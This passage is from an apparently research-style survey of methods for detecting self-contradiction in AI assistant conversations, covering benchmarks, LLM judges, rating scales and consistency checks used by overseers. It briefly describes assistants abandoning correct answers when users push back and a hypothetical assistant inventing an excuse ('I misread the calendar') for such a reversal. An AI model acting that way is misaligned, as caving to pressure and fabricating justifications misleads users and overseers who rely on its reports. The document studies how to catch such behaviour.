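The same benchmark tests whether models stick to their earlier statements. Models can change their answers in light of new evidence and are penalised only for unjustified changes, commonly abandoning a correct answer because the user questioned it. The pass rate on these tests fell from 33.3% in shorter conversations to 20.0% in those with three to five minutes of user audio. Both rates are low partly by design, because the people who recorded the conversations kept going until a model failed.

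### Early dialogue datasets

Researchers first treated contradiction in dialogue as a form of natural language inference (NLI). *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) describes the main datasets. Dialogue NLI (2019) labels pairs of sentences from dialogues and descriptions of a speaker's persona as entailment, neutral or contradiction. DECODE (2021) labels whether the last message in a conversation contradicts the earlier ones. CDConv (2022), a Chinese dataset, distinguishes contradictions within a single sentence, contradictions with the conversation's history, and role confusion, where a speaker mixes up who is who.

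A persona description fixes the facts about a speaker, much as the photographs behind SNLI fix the facts about a scene. This works for an invented character whose facts never change, but no such description exists for Alice's appointments. A detector also has to track who is speaking, as CDConv's role confusion category shows. If Alice says "I'm allergic to penicillin" and her doctor says "I'm not allergic to penicillin", both statements can be true.

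### Checking one claim at a time

Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, check an assistant's messages in order, as follows:

1. A language model splits the latest message into separate claims, using the earlier conversation to work out what words like "it" refer to. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" becomes one claim about embroidery and another about what the assistant knew.
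2. The model checks each claim against a reference document and a store of claims from earlier messages.
3. It sorts the claims that it couldn't verify into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (mostly opinions and personal experiences) and abstentions, where the assistant says that it doesn't know.
4. The verified and out-of-scope claims go into the store, and the rest are dropped.

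The last step lets an assistant correct some of its mistakes without penalty. If the reference document refutes a claim, the claim never enters the store, so a later correction doesn't contradict anything there. Opinions do enter the store, but VISTA has no label for a speaker who openly changes one.

Contradictions were rare in the conversations that Lewis and colleagues first studied. Three linguistics students labelled 888 claims from 140 conversations and found only eight contradicted. The researchers had chosen 20 of the conversations because VISTA, running on a DeepSeek model, had reported a contradiction in them. By the students' labels, at least 12 of those 20 reports were false alarms.

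The researchers tested VISTA on 500 dialogues from another dataset. In 250 of them, a model's message contradicts something the same speaker said earlier, and the other 250 are consistent. The table gives the F1 scores for detecting contradictions. The middle column is for a version of VISTA that also shows the model the full dialogue in steps 2 and 3, and the last column is for a plain LLM judge.

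| Model | VISTA | VISTA with full dialogue | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9% | 86.1% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 82.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6% | 74.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6% | 72.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 42.7% | 67.0% |

Showing the model the full dialogue raised F1 by between 9.3 and 61.2 percentage points. With GPT-5, the share of contradictions that VISTA found rose from 15% to 86%. Lewis and colleagues explain the gain with two claims, that the assistant's brother lives out of town and that he lives in the city. On their own, these claims could be about two brothers, but the conversation shows that there is only one. The store may also have caused some of the missed contradictions. These dialogues have no reference document, so a strict model could have classified many ordinary statements as lacking evidence and dropped them before anything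 could contradict them.

With GPT-5, the strongest model, the plain judge found contradictions better than either version of VISTA, though splitting messages into claims still shows which claim is at fault. The plain judge's 67.0% with Llama is not evidence that it can detect contradictions, because a program that called every dialogue contradictory would score 66.7%.

Even GPT-5's plain judge wrongly flagged 20 of the 250 consistent dialogues. At that rate, if only one conversation in 100 contained a contradiction, about nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms. The dialogues are also labelled only as contradictory or not, so these scores don't measure how well a judge can tell a correction from a contradiction.

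### Changes that the user asked for

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) tries to remove legitimate changes before looking for contradictions. A language model converts each message into triples, such as "brand – has slogan – Fueling your day", and a program compares the new triples with the old ones. Each triple also records whether the relation can have several values at once, a possibility that *TOKI*'s definition does not cover.

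In their main example, a user is launching a coffee brand with the slogan "Morning Spark: Fueling your day" and asks whom it will attract. The assistant suggests young professionals who want an energetic start. The user then asks to change the slogan to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind", which suits a decaf line better, and the assistant now suggests people who want a calm morning. The program could easily report a conflict between the two slogans, since they have nearly opposite meanings and fill the same slot. It avoids this in three steps:

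1. It recognises from the words "change the slogan to" that the user is revising something.
2. It finds the stored triple that the user is revising, which is the one with the old slogan.
3. It leaves that triple out when it compares the new message with earlier ones.

The program ignores the old slogan for only one turn and keeps it in the store. If the assistant mentions the new slogan again ten messages later, the program will apparently compare it with the old one and could report the conflict it avoided earlier. Marking the old slogan as expired would prevent this.

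The filter also checks only what the user writes, so it makes no exception for an assistant that corrects itself. In another of Shil and Samui's examples, an assistant says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and, three turns later, that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The program matches "metabolism" with "metabolic rate" and detects a negation in only one of the two claims. It gives every conflict of this type a confidence of 0.95, so the message's score for logic is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. A score that low caps the message's overall quality at 0.40, below the 0.60 needed to pass. Judging by the rules, the result would probably be the same if the assistant had begun with "I was wrong earlier".

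Users can change their own slogans, but not the facts about how breakfast affects metabolism. If a user wrote "Change that to no effect" about a claim that breakfast affects metabolism, and the assistant complied, the filter might also excuse a reversal that an overseer would want to know about.

The breakfast example also contains a false alarm. Between the two conflicting claims, the assistant says that carbohydrates are the body's preferred fuel. This conflicts with nothing, but it gets a logic score of only 0.55. Shil and Samui report that the message passes, but under their own rule a logic score below 0.60 caps the overall quality at 0.40, so the message should fail. Only one of the six conversations they built to test the program's mechanisms tests revisions, which is far too few to show how reliably the filter recognises the many ways people ask for a change.

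### Small shifts of emphasis

Some changes are hard to notice because no single word changes to its opposite. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on pairs of conversations about the same document. In each pair, one conversation has a fault in exactly one assistant message. To get credit, a judge has to pick the better conversation, find the faulty message and name the type of fault from a list of seven.

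One of the seven is self-contradiction. The model that wrote the conversations had instructions to make the contradiction subtle, for example by having the assistant call something the "primary factor" and later "one of several factors". In the better conversation, the assistant keeps its qualifiers the same or says what has changed and why.

The two phrases in this example are logically compatible, since the primary factor can be one of several. The second phrase only suggests that the factor isn't especially important, so the conflict is one of implicature. The strict judge in *Beyond Correctness* could not count it as a contradiction. Yet a user who planned around the "primary factor" would reasonably want to know that the assistant had stopped describing it that way.

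The benchmark's automatic checks approved 96 pairs with a self-contradiction. All 21 judges got the same result on only two of them. On each of the other 94, at least one judge was completely right and at least one was not. By comparison, the judges were unanimous on 52 of 156 pairs in which the assistant had invented an answer. Catching a self-contradiction therefore depends heavily on the judge, though these counts don't measure how often a typical judge caught one. The four strongest judges, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled most self-contradictions correctly. The weakest judges often labelled them as evasion.

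Tang and colleagues studied the mistakes of Claude Opus 4.7 and wrote four new prompts for it. In one, they reminded the model that a contradiction counts even if it concerns a side remark. None of the prompts made it as accurate as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was with the original prompt. All the judges were told that one of the two conversations contained a fault, which a monitor wouldn't be told. The results therefore don't show how often the judges would have flagged a conversation without a fault.

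### Conflicts that users introduce

Users also say things that don't fit with what they said before. Wang and colleagues classify a user's latest message as normal dialogue, an explicit revision of an earlier request, or an implicit conflict, where a new request is incompatible with an earlier one that the user hasn't withdrawn. In their example, a man asks for help planning a trip that avoids crowded places for himself, his wife and their children. He later asks to add a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. He may have forgotten about the children, or he may be planning an evening without them.

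Requests aren't true or false, so a conflict between requests isn't a contradiction between claims. But the assistant, like a contradiction detector, has to decide whether the earlier statement still applies. Unlike a detector reading a finished transcript, it can ask the user.

One test used 300 conversations, of which 127 contained an implicit conflict. GPT-5.5 identified 11% of the conflicts, Claude Opus 4.8 43%, and Kimi K2.6, the best model without special training, 55%. Models often mistook the conflicts they missed for normal dialogue. A model with only 4 billion parameters found 84% after training on artificial examples. In a separate test on 60 of the conflicts, 16 models replied to the user without being told to look for problems, and on average they pointed out the conflict 20% of the time.

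These low scores are less worrying than they look. The researchers first searched 152 real conversations, chosen as especially suitable, for implicit conflicts and found none they could identify reliably, so annotators wrote the conflicts instead. A model that accepts the jazz show as a normal addition to the trip may be making a reasonable guess, since many parents hire babysitters. The small model's training examples also followed the researchers' own definitions, so its 84% partly measures how well it learned those definitions.

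### Grading two sentences without the conversation

A score for two sentences on their own can estimate whether they would conflict if they were about the same thing at the same time and the speaker still held both. It can't show whether those conditions hold. A detector could be 99% confident that "Tuesday" conflicts with "Thursday" in all five versions of Alice's conversation, even though only one contains a fault. Missing context can also hide contradictions, as with the brother who lives both in the city and out of town. Raising the threshold would remove some false alarms but miss more cases like the brother's, and lowering it would do the opposite.

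Pair scores can still help decide which parts of a conversation to check, provided a judge then reads what was said between the two statements. The judge may not need every word, since Wang and colleagues' small model did best when it saw only the beginning and end of each assistant reply. Its F1 fell by about 2.5 percentage points when they removed the replies, and by about as much when they kept them in full. A system that stores claims for later comparison should also record who made each claim, whether they were playing a role, and whether they have since withdrawn it.

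A judge that reads the whole conversation still needs a rule for which changes to excuse, and the benchmarks use different rules. SKG-Eval excuses a change that the user requested, RankJudge one that the assistant openly explains, and Audio MultiChallenge one that is justified. Suppose Alice says "Are you sure? I thought it was Wednesday", and the assistant replies "You're right, sorry, I misread the calendar. It's on Wednesday." The assistant has admitted the change and given a reason, so RankJudge's rule would seem to excuse it. But if the calendar still shows Tuesday, the assistant has abandoned its correct first answer because Alice questioned it, and has made up an excuse. A judge would have to see the calendar to distinguish this from an honest correction, because the conversation would read the same either way.

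## Do graded scores agree with people and with themselves?

A judge that can see both the conversation and the calendar may still give an unreliable grade. Suppose it rates the conflict between "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" 8 out of 10. An overseer could test that number in four ways:

- The same judge rates the pair again.
- Someone rewords the instructions, and the judge rates the pair once more.
- Other judges rate it.
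- People rate it.

A judge can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A program that gives every pair a 5 is perfectly consistent but useless. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how misaligned other models' answers were. Across three runs, 94% of its scores were identical, but its agreement with a second judge was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63). Some judges are not even consistent with themselves. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 45% of the variation in scores was noise from the judges.

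*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking that a judge's scores stay consistent across prompt changes before comparing them with people's scores. A good match with people means little if it depends on one wording of the prompt.

### Rating the same pair a hundred times

In 2024, Huntsman and colleagues ran an early version of the first test. They had ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 rate each pair of claims 100 times with the same prompt, on a scale from 0 (inconsistent) to 10 (consistent). Individual ratings of the same pair sometimes varied, but the distributions of ratings were almost the same when they repeated the whole experiment.

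For some pairs of claims, ChatGPT 3.5's ratings clustered around two different scores. One pair consisted of the claims that the theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated and that the earth is flat. These claims are unrelated, so the prompt's rules call for a 10. But the model sometimes gave them a 0, with the explanation that science supports the first claim and refutes the second, so if one is true the other must be false. The error was to treat a difference in truth as a conflict between the claims. The researchers found no such mistake in the explanations they checked from ChatGPT 4, whose ratings varied more when the relation between two claims was ambiguous.

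Huntsman and colleagues blame the lower peak on the weaker model's logic, but the conflicting instructions in their prompt may also contribute. One instruction calls for a 0 when one claim is true and the other false, and ChatGPT 3.5 may have followed it in some runs and ignored it in others. Repeating the runs without that instruction would show whether the lower peak disappears. The researchers experimented with the prompt a good deal, but they report ratings for only the final version.

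They suggest either averaging unstable ratings or treating two peaks as a warning to change the prompt or use a stronger model. The warning is more useful here because equal numbers of 0s and 10s average to 5, which would present two unrelated claims as half inconsistent. The experiment didn't include human ratings, so it can't show whether people would agree even with ChatGPT 4's steadier scores.

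### How people and models use a scale of likelihood

Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) compared models with people directly in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. Their dataset, ProbCOPA, takes 105 situations from an older test of common sense, each with two possible effects. This gives 210 inferences from a situation to a possible effect. One situation is a drought, and its possible effects are that the crops perished and that the water became contaminated. The older test asked which effect was more likely, while ProbCOPA asks how likely each one is.

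The researchers recruited 328 native English speakers, who each rated up to 30 inferences on a slider from 0 to 100. A chart translated the numbers into words, such as "unlikely" for 16 to 34 and "totally even chance" for 50. Participants first practised on five examples and got feedback. After the researchers excluded people who failed more than one of five attention checks, each inference had 25 to 30 ratings.

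The means of these ratings were very stable. When a new group of 30 people rated 30 of the inferences, their mean ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original means. For another group, who saw slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97. The corresponding figure for Uncertain NLI was 0.73, but its averages came from only two or three people, and averages of so few ratings are much noisier. If individual ratings of an inference have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 28 ratings has a standard error of 20/√28, or about 4 points, while the average of two has one of about 14.

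Individual people still disagreed, especially about inferences with median ratings near the middle of the scale. They did not closely agree on a medium rating for any inference. Their ratings of each inference formed a single broad peak, whereas Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found separate groups of readers for some pairs. Kamath and colleagues suggest that sharp splits may not arise with suitable material. But a statistical test on 28 ratings could easily miss a small second group.

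Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rated every inference 30 times with the same chart. Their median ratings were close to people's for effects that people considered very likely or very unlikely. They were much further off for the other effects, because the models rarely used the middle of the scale. GPT-5 used the middle most, but it too seldom gave a rating near 50.

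Gemini 3's 30 ratings of each inference were also less spread out than people's for all 210 inferences, and the other models' ratings almost never varied as much as people's. If a score is meant to estimate the average human judgment, a model that always returns the same number is fine as long as the number is right. But the spread of its repeated ratings then can't be used to estimate how much readers disagree. In a smaller experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 typically gave the same number all 30 times, so it would pass the first of the four tests almost perfectly, but the spread of its ratings would give no information about human disagreement.

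Kamath and colleagues tried several ways to make the models more like people:

- They raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Models often began to produce endless random text before their ratings varied as much as people's.
- They gave the model a different persona for each rating, such as a 23-year-old barista in Ottawa. This had little effect.
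- They let the models reason for longer, which didn't significantly change the median rating of any of the 30 inferences they tried.
- They pooled the ratings of all the models. This brought the distribution closer to people's, but a second group of people was closer still.

ProbCOPA measures likelihood, not conflict. In one item, a girl looked pale, and the possible effect is that her father read her a story. That effect is not especially likely, but it does not conflict with her looking pale. Still, if models avoid the middle of the scale when they rate likelihood, they may well do the same when they rate conflict.

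### Why the middle matters most

A yes-or-no label is enough for a detector to separate plain contradictions from unrelated claims. A graded score is useful for the pairs in between, which include most pairs that are in tension without contradicting each other. Individual people also disagree most about these pairs, so comparing a judge with one or two annotators will poorly measure how well it does.

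Suppose Alice's file says she is allergic to penicillin. People might rate the conflict with "Her mother doesn't remember any reaction" at 35 out of 100, and the conflict with "Her doctor prescribed penicillin last year" at 60. A judge that avoids the middle of the scale might return 10 and 90. The order is right, but an overseer would ignore the first conflict and treat the second as a near-contradiction. If the judge returned 10 for both, the scores would not even show which conflict is stronger.

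When a judge avoids the middle of the scale, its scores also work like yes-or-no labels, so moving the alarm threshold within that range has little effect. An overseer who gets too many alarms might raise the threshold from 40 to 70, but if the judge gives few scores between those values, the number of alarms will barely change.

### Internal measures and explicit ratings

A judge's rating may also contain less information than the model's internal state. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from psychological research on reading. The stories in each pair differ in only one passage. In one version of the title story, Mary is a vegetarian who later orders a cheeseburger. In the other, nothing earlier in the story conflicts with her order.

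Perplexity, which rises with the average surprisal of the words in a sentence, was higher for the cheeseburger sentence and its equivalents in other stories when the sentence conflicted with what came before. It distinguished the two versions with 69% to 88% accuracy, depending on the model. Probes that read the model's activations at the end of the same sentence reached 80% to 96%, but only 60% to 82% at the end of the story.

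The models then rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 versions of the prompt. The largest average gap between coherent and incoherent stories was 1.66 points, from Llama 3.1 70B, although the paper's averages for this model, 6.47 and 4.61, are 1.86 apart. Four of the six models had a gap of less than one point. Asking for a true-or-false answer about whether the story was coherent worked no better. The two reasoning models had gaps of 1.18 and 0.28, and they sometimes found fault with harmless details, such as a man who does extra exercise before and after his walks.

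The comparison favours the internal measures, so it doesn't establish that the models detect the conflict and fail to report it. The researchers knew which sentence to examine and trained the probes on labelled stories, whereas the rating prompts didn't identify that sentence. As de Langis and colleagues point out, the internal measures may also respond to anything unexpected, and a good story can contain many surprises without contradicting itself. One of the three wordings of the rating prompt may also have narrowed the gap, because it asked about the story's "quality" but defined the ends of the scale in terms of coherence.

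The study also has no human ratings on the same scale. Its data on people are reading times, which can't show how many points a reader would deduct for one cheeseburger in an otherwise sensible story. A drop from 6.5 to 4.6 might be about right. The gaps near zero are harder to defend, because a score that barely changes when a story contradicts itself can't grade conflict, whatever ratings people would have given.

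### Does the choice of scale matter?

The stories were rated on a seven-point scale, while Huntsman and colleagues used 0 to 10 and Kamath and colleagues used 0 to 100. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of scale affects how closely models' scores agree with people's. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100.

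They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if the raters agree perfectly. Unlike rank correlation, it falls if one rater consistently gives higher scores than another, so it is the better measure when an overseer will act on the score itself. The table gives the ICC between the students' average score and the models'.

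| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxic language | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Quality of chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All tasks together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Scores on the 0 to 5 scale agreed best with people overall, but the advantage over 0 to 100 is small and does not hold for every task. There is also no obvious reason why 0 to 10 should do worse than both of the other scales, since raters could use fractions and a 3.5 out of 5 means the same as a 7 out of 10. Still, the result isn't pure luck. In a repeat of the test with two of the models at four temperatures, the 0 to 5 scale came first or tied for first in six of the eight combinations.

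None of the six benchmarks specifically tests contradiction. The closest is the summary benchmark, where factual consistency with the original text is one of four criteria, along with relevance, coherence and fluency. The study therefore can't show which scale is best for grading conflict. It does suggest that the task matters much more than the scale, since agreement ranges from about 0.5 to 0.9 across tasks. On summaries, the models didn't agree well with one another, since the reliability of their average score on the shortest scale was 0.57, compared with 0.93 for the students.

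Scores from different scales also aren't interchangeable. Li and colleagues converted each model's ratings of chatbot answers to a common range, but its scores on the three scales still had an average ICC of only 0.74. If one monitoring tool rates a conflict 4 out of 5 and another gives a rating of 80 out of 100, an overseer can't assume the two scores mean the same thing.

### Averaging

The simplest remedy for an unstable score is to collect several scores and combine them. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested this on a task that includes conflict between claims. Three open models each judged three times, with the same prompt, whether a summary was consistent with its source article. One article is about a white humpback whale travelling up the east coast of Australia, but its summary states that the whale was captured off the Western Isles.

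The table shows each judge's agreement with itself and its accuracy. Accuracy is the average of the share of consistent summaries and the share of inconsistent summaries that the judge labelled correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Agreement with itself (alpha) | One run | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
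| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

A majority vote raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. Switching off sampling made each model give the same answer every time but did not make it more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier say that it harms performance, but for all three models the loss is no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that it makes little difference. These models are also well behind current ones, and the labels were only yes or no, so the test doesn't show how much averaging would improve a graded score.

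Averaging a judge's repeated ratings reduces noise but not bias. If people rate a conflict 5 on average, and a judge's ratings average 7 with a standard deviation of 2, the mean of 16 ratings from that judge has a standard error of 0.5 but is still centred on 7. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this pattern in essay scoring, where each judge erred in its own direction, and concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved the average score of each of 11 judges by at most 9 points out of 1,000, so random sampling did not cause the bias. Combining different models may cancel some of the bias, but not any that they share, such as a tendency to avoid the middle of the scale.

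### Comparing pairs

Judges can be inconsistent when they compare two items, even though deciding which of two conflicts is sharper might be easier than putting a number on either. When Haldar and Hockenmaier's three models had to choose the better of two chatbot conversations, their agreement with themselves was 0.27 to 0.56, lower than on the summaries. The two tasks differ too much to attribute the lower agreement to comparison itself. Li and colleagues also cite research in which judges preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

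Comparisons have worked better as training material. When Wang and colleagues trained their model to estimate probabilities, they also used pairs of statements for which they knew only which was more likely. The training penalty for such a pair is

penalty = max(0, m − (p₁ − p₂))

where p₁ is the model's estimate for the more likely statement, p₂ its estimate for the other, and m the margin by which the first should be higher. With a margin of 0.1 and estimates of 0.40 and 0.35, the penalty is 0.05. If the estimates are at least 0.1 apart in the right direction, it is zero.

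This training helped the model tell whether new evidence strengthens or weakens a claim, a task very close to detecting tension. Accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.9% on one set of questions and from 81.2% to 87.6% on another, though part of the gain probably came from practice, because the training pairs included questions of the same kind. On Uncertain NLI, which includes contradictions, the model's rank correlation with people's judgments did not change. Even with better ordering, the overseer still has to choose a cutoff, since the milder of two conflicts may also be serious.

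### Anchored scales and recalibration

An anchored scale attaches a description to each number or range so that different judges use the numbers in the same way. ProbCOPA's chart is an example. The people who used it gave very stable average ratings, but they had also practised with feedback, and no group rated the inferences without the chart, so we can't tell how much the chart helped. The models had the chart in their prompts and still avoided the range around "totally even chance". Anchors alone evidently don't prevent this, although the models might have avoided that range even more without them. Nobody in that study rated conflicts. A scale for conflict would need descriptions that make clear what the number measures, such as improbability or seriousness.

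Recalibration corrects a judge's scores without changing the judge. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does this with a statistical model that estimates each rater's severity, or how strict or lenient they are. The researchers used human ratings of hateful comments to set the scale, then estimated where nine language models fell on it. All nine were more likely than the median person to call a comment hateful. An overseer who knows a judge's severity can adjust for it, but a new version of the judge would need a new estimate, because models from the same company sometimes differed widely.

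Correcting for severity is not enough. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, removing each judge's average bias reduced its errors, but the judges still fell short of the human standard. Neither study tested conflict between claims. A correction also can't recover distinctions the judge never made. If a judge gives 90 both to pairs that people rate 60 and to pairs that people rate 90, no formula applied to its scores can separate the two groups.

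Retraining can bring a model's scores closer to people's ratings because it changes how the model scores each pair. The best evidence that this works on material that includes contradictions comes from Wang and colleagues, whose trained model matched people's ratings on Uncertain NLI better than prompted models did. But a model can learn to use the middle of the scale correctly only if the human ratings there are reliable, which requires more than two or three raters per pair.

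## Does inconsistency show that an answer is wrong?

An overseer usually wants to find false answers, but even a judge that graded conflicts exactly as people do would find only answers that clash. If two answers strictly contradict each other, at least one is false, so a contradiction can prove that a system makes mistakes even when nobody knows the right answers. In the test of legal events in *Time as Structure*, for example, one model contradicted itself about the order of 52% of the pairs. At least one of its two answers about each of those pairs was wrong, so its overall error rate was at least 26%.

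Consistency guarantees nothing in return. A model that reversed the order of every pair would never contradict itself and would always be wrong.

### Testing systems that people cannot grade

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using this logic on systems whose answers people can't grade. Each of their consistency checks relies on a rule of this form:

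P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

The x's are questions and the y's are their right answers. If relation P holds among the questions, relation Q must hold among the right answers. The tester needs to know this rule but doesn't need to know any of the answers. If a system's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong.

The clearest example is chess, where programs already play far better than people. If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating the board doesn't change the game, so a program should evaluate both versions the same way. Leela Chess Zero usually did, but in 0.09% of 200,000 random positions, its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Rotating or mirroring a position changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69%. Even a beginner can see that at least one of the two estimates must be badly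 wrong, though not which one. Letting the program search eight times as many positions before answering removed most of these failures but not all.

Forecasts are also hard to grade, because the right answers aren't known yet. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Fluri and colleagues ran similar checks on GPT-4. When they asked for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it wouldn't, the two answers summed to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 for 10.9% of the questions. GPT-4 failed 58.8% of checks based on Bayes' rule, but that figure overstates the difference between the two results, because the Bayes score is a square root and a discrepancy of only 0.04 was enough to fail.

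A model that passes one check may still fail another. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering, its failures on negated questions fell to 2.9%, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### Inconsistency as a guaranteed betting profit

Fluri and colleagues scored each kind of check on its own scale, so a 0.2 on one couldn't be compared with a 0.2 on another. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, solved this by measuring every violation in money. Their program works as follows:

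1. It collects questions from forecasting websites, or has a language model write them from news articles.
2. GPT-4o turns these into related questions. From one question it can write the negation, and from two it can write a question about whether both events will happen.
3. For checks that combine questions, a model rates how relevant they are to each other, and the program keeps the best combinations. This avoids questions about SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest.
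4. Another model call rejects sets of questions that don't have the intended logical relation.
5. The forecaster answers each question separately, and the program calculates how much a trader could earn from any inconsistency.

In the last step, the program treats each probability as a price in a betting market. If the prices are inconsistent, a trader can combine bets to profit whatever happens. With fixed prices, the trader could repeat these bets forever, so the market adjusts its prices as the trader bets. Someone who moves a claim's price from *p* to *p′* earns ln(*p′*/*p*) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − *p′*)/(1 − *p*)) if it is false, where a negative number is a loss. The violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

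Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that Alice's clinic will move her appointment, and 0.6 to the claim that it won't. The trader's best plan is to push the first price down to about 0.45 and the second to about 0.55. If the clinic moves the appointment, the trader loses 10.65 cents on the first claim and gains 11.66 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 9.62 cents on the first and loses 8.61 on the second. The profit is about one cent either way. For any claim with probability *p* and negation with probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is:

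−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of one cent or more as a failed check. Probabilities of 0.89 for a claim and 0.01 for its negation miss a total of 1 by 0.1, just as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but they would cost the forecaster 5.7 cents. The first implies an 11% chance that the claim is false and the second only 1%, a much bigger disagreement than with 0.5 and 0.6.

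They then tested whether forecasters with smaller violations were more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so a lower score is better. The table gives the correlation between the betting measure and the Brier score for four of their ten checks. A positive number means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

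| Check | Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | P(A and B) must lie within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | P(A or B) must lie within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |

Only the conditional check exceeded 0.9, and only on one set of questions. On news questions, the result for the negation check, which seems the most basic, was the reverse of what you would expect. A forecaster can pass the negation check by answering 50% to everything, but conditional probabilities are harder to get right by following a fixed rule.

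The correlations come from a small number of forecasters built on eight models, and better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. The correlations also compare whole forecasters, so they may help someone choose which forecaster to trust but don't show which of its answers are wrong. Paleka and colleagues tried replacing a forecaster's answers with the consistent prices the trader would have set. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks they used but did not reliably make it more accurate.

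### Writing the same sentence twice

Most of what models write is prose without probabilities. In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) tested whether models would contradict their own descriptions of people and other subjects with Wikipedia pages. For each sentence in a description, they showed the model the preceding text and asked for a new sentence on the same point. ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, and then that he was born in 1960.

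Annotators found such contradictions for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. This figure isn't the share of its original sentences that were false, because the mistake could be in the new sentence instead. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false, as in the Freeman example, since he was born in 1957. These pairs are contraries, which means they can't both be true but can both be false, so finding that one sentence is false doesn't show that the other is true.

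The annotators couldn't settle 35.2% of the contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search. A fact-checking program that relies on finding sources would have missed those, but comparing the two sentences still reveals that the model made something up. ChatGPT detected its own contradictions fairly well, with 84% precision and 83% recall. All four models in the study are now very old, so its figures are a poor guide to how often current models contradict themselves.

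### Grouping many answers by meaning

Two answers can agree by luck, so later methods collect more. The best known is semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
2. Use an NLI classifier to put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
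3. Calculate each group's share of the answers.
4. Calculate the entropy of these shares, with the formula used earlier for readers' votes.

Grouping by entailment prevents differences in wording from looking like uncertainty. "He was born in 1957" and "His birth year was 1957" entail each other, so they go in one group. "He was born in the 1950s" goes in another because it doesn't entail either of them, although all three can be true. Answers can therefore have high semantic entropy without contradicting each other.

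In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered D to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. Its next-word probabilities showed no doubt at all. But when the researchers sampled five answers, they got D, A, B, D and C, which form four groups:

H = 0.4 × 1.32 + 3 × 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.92 bits

Only one option can be right, so at most two of the five answers were correct. A model whose probabilities left no doubt about D would be expected to repeat it every time, so the researchers presumably sampled with different settings. Either way, the spread of answers revealed uncertainty that was missing from the original probabilities.

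### Changing what surrounds the question

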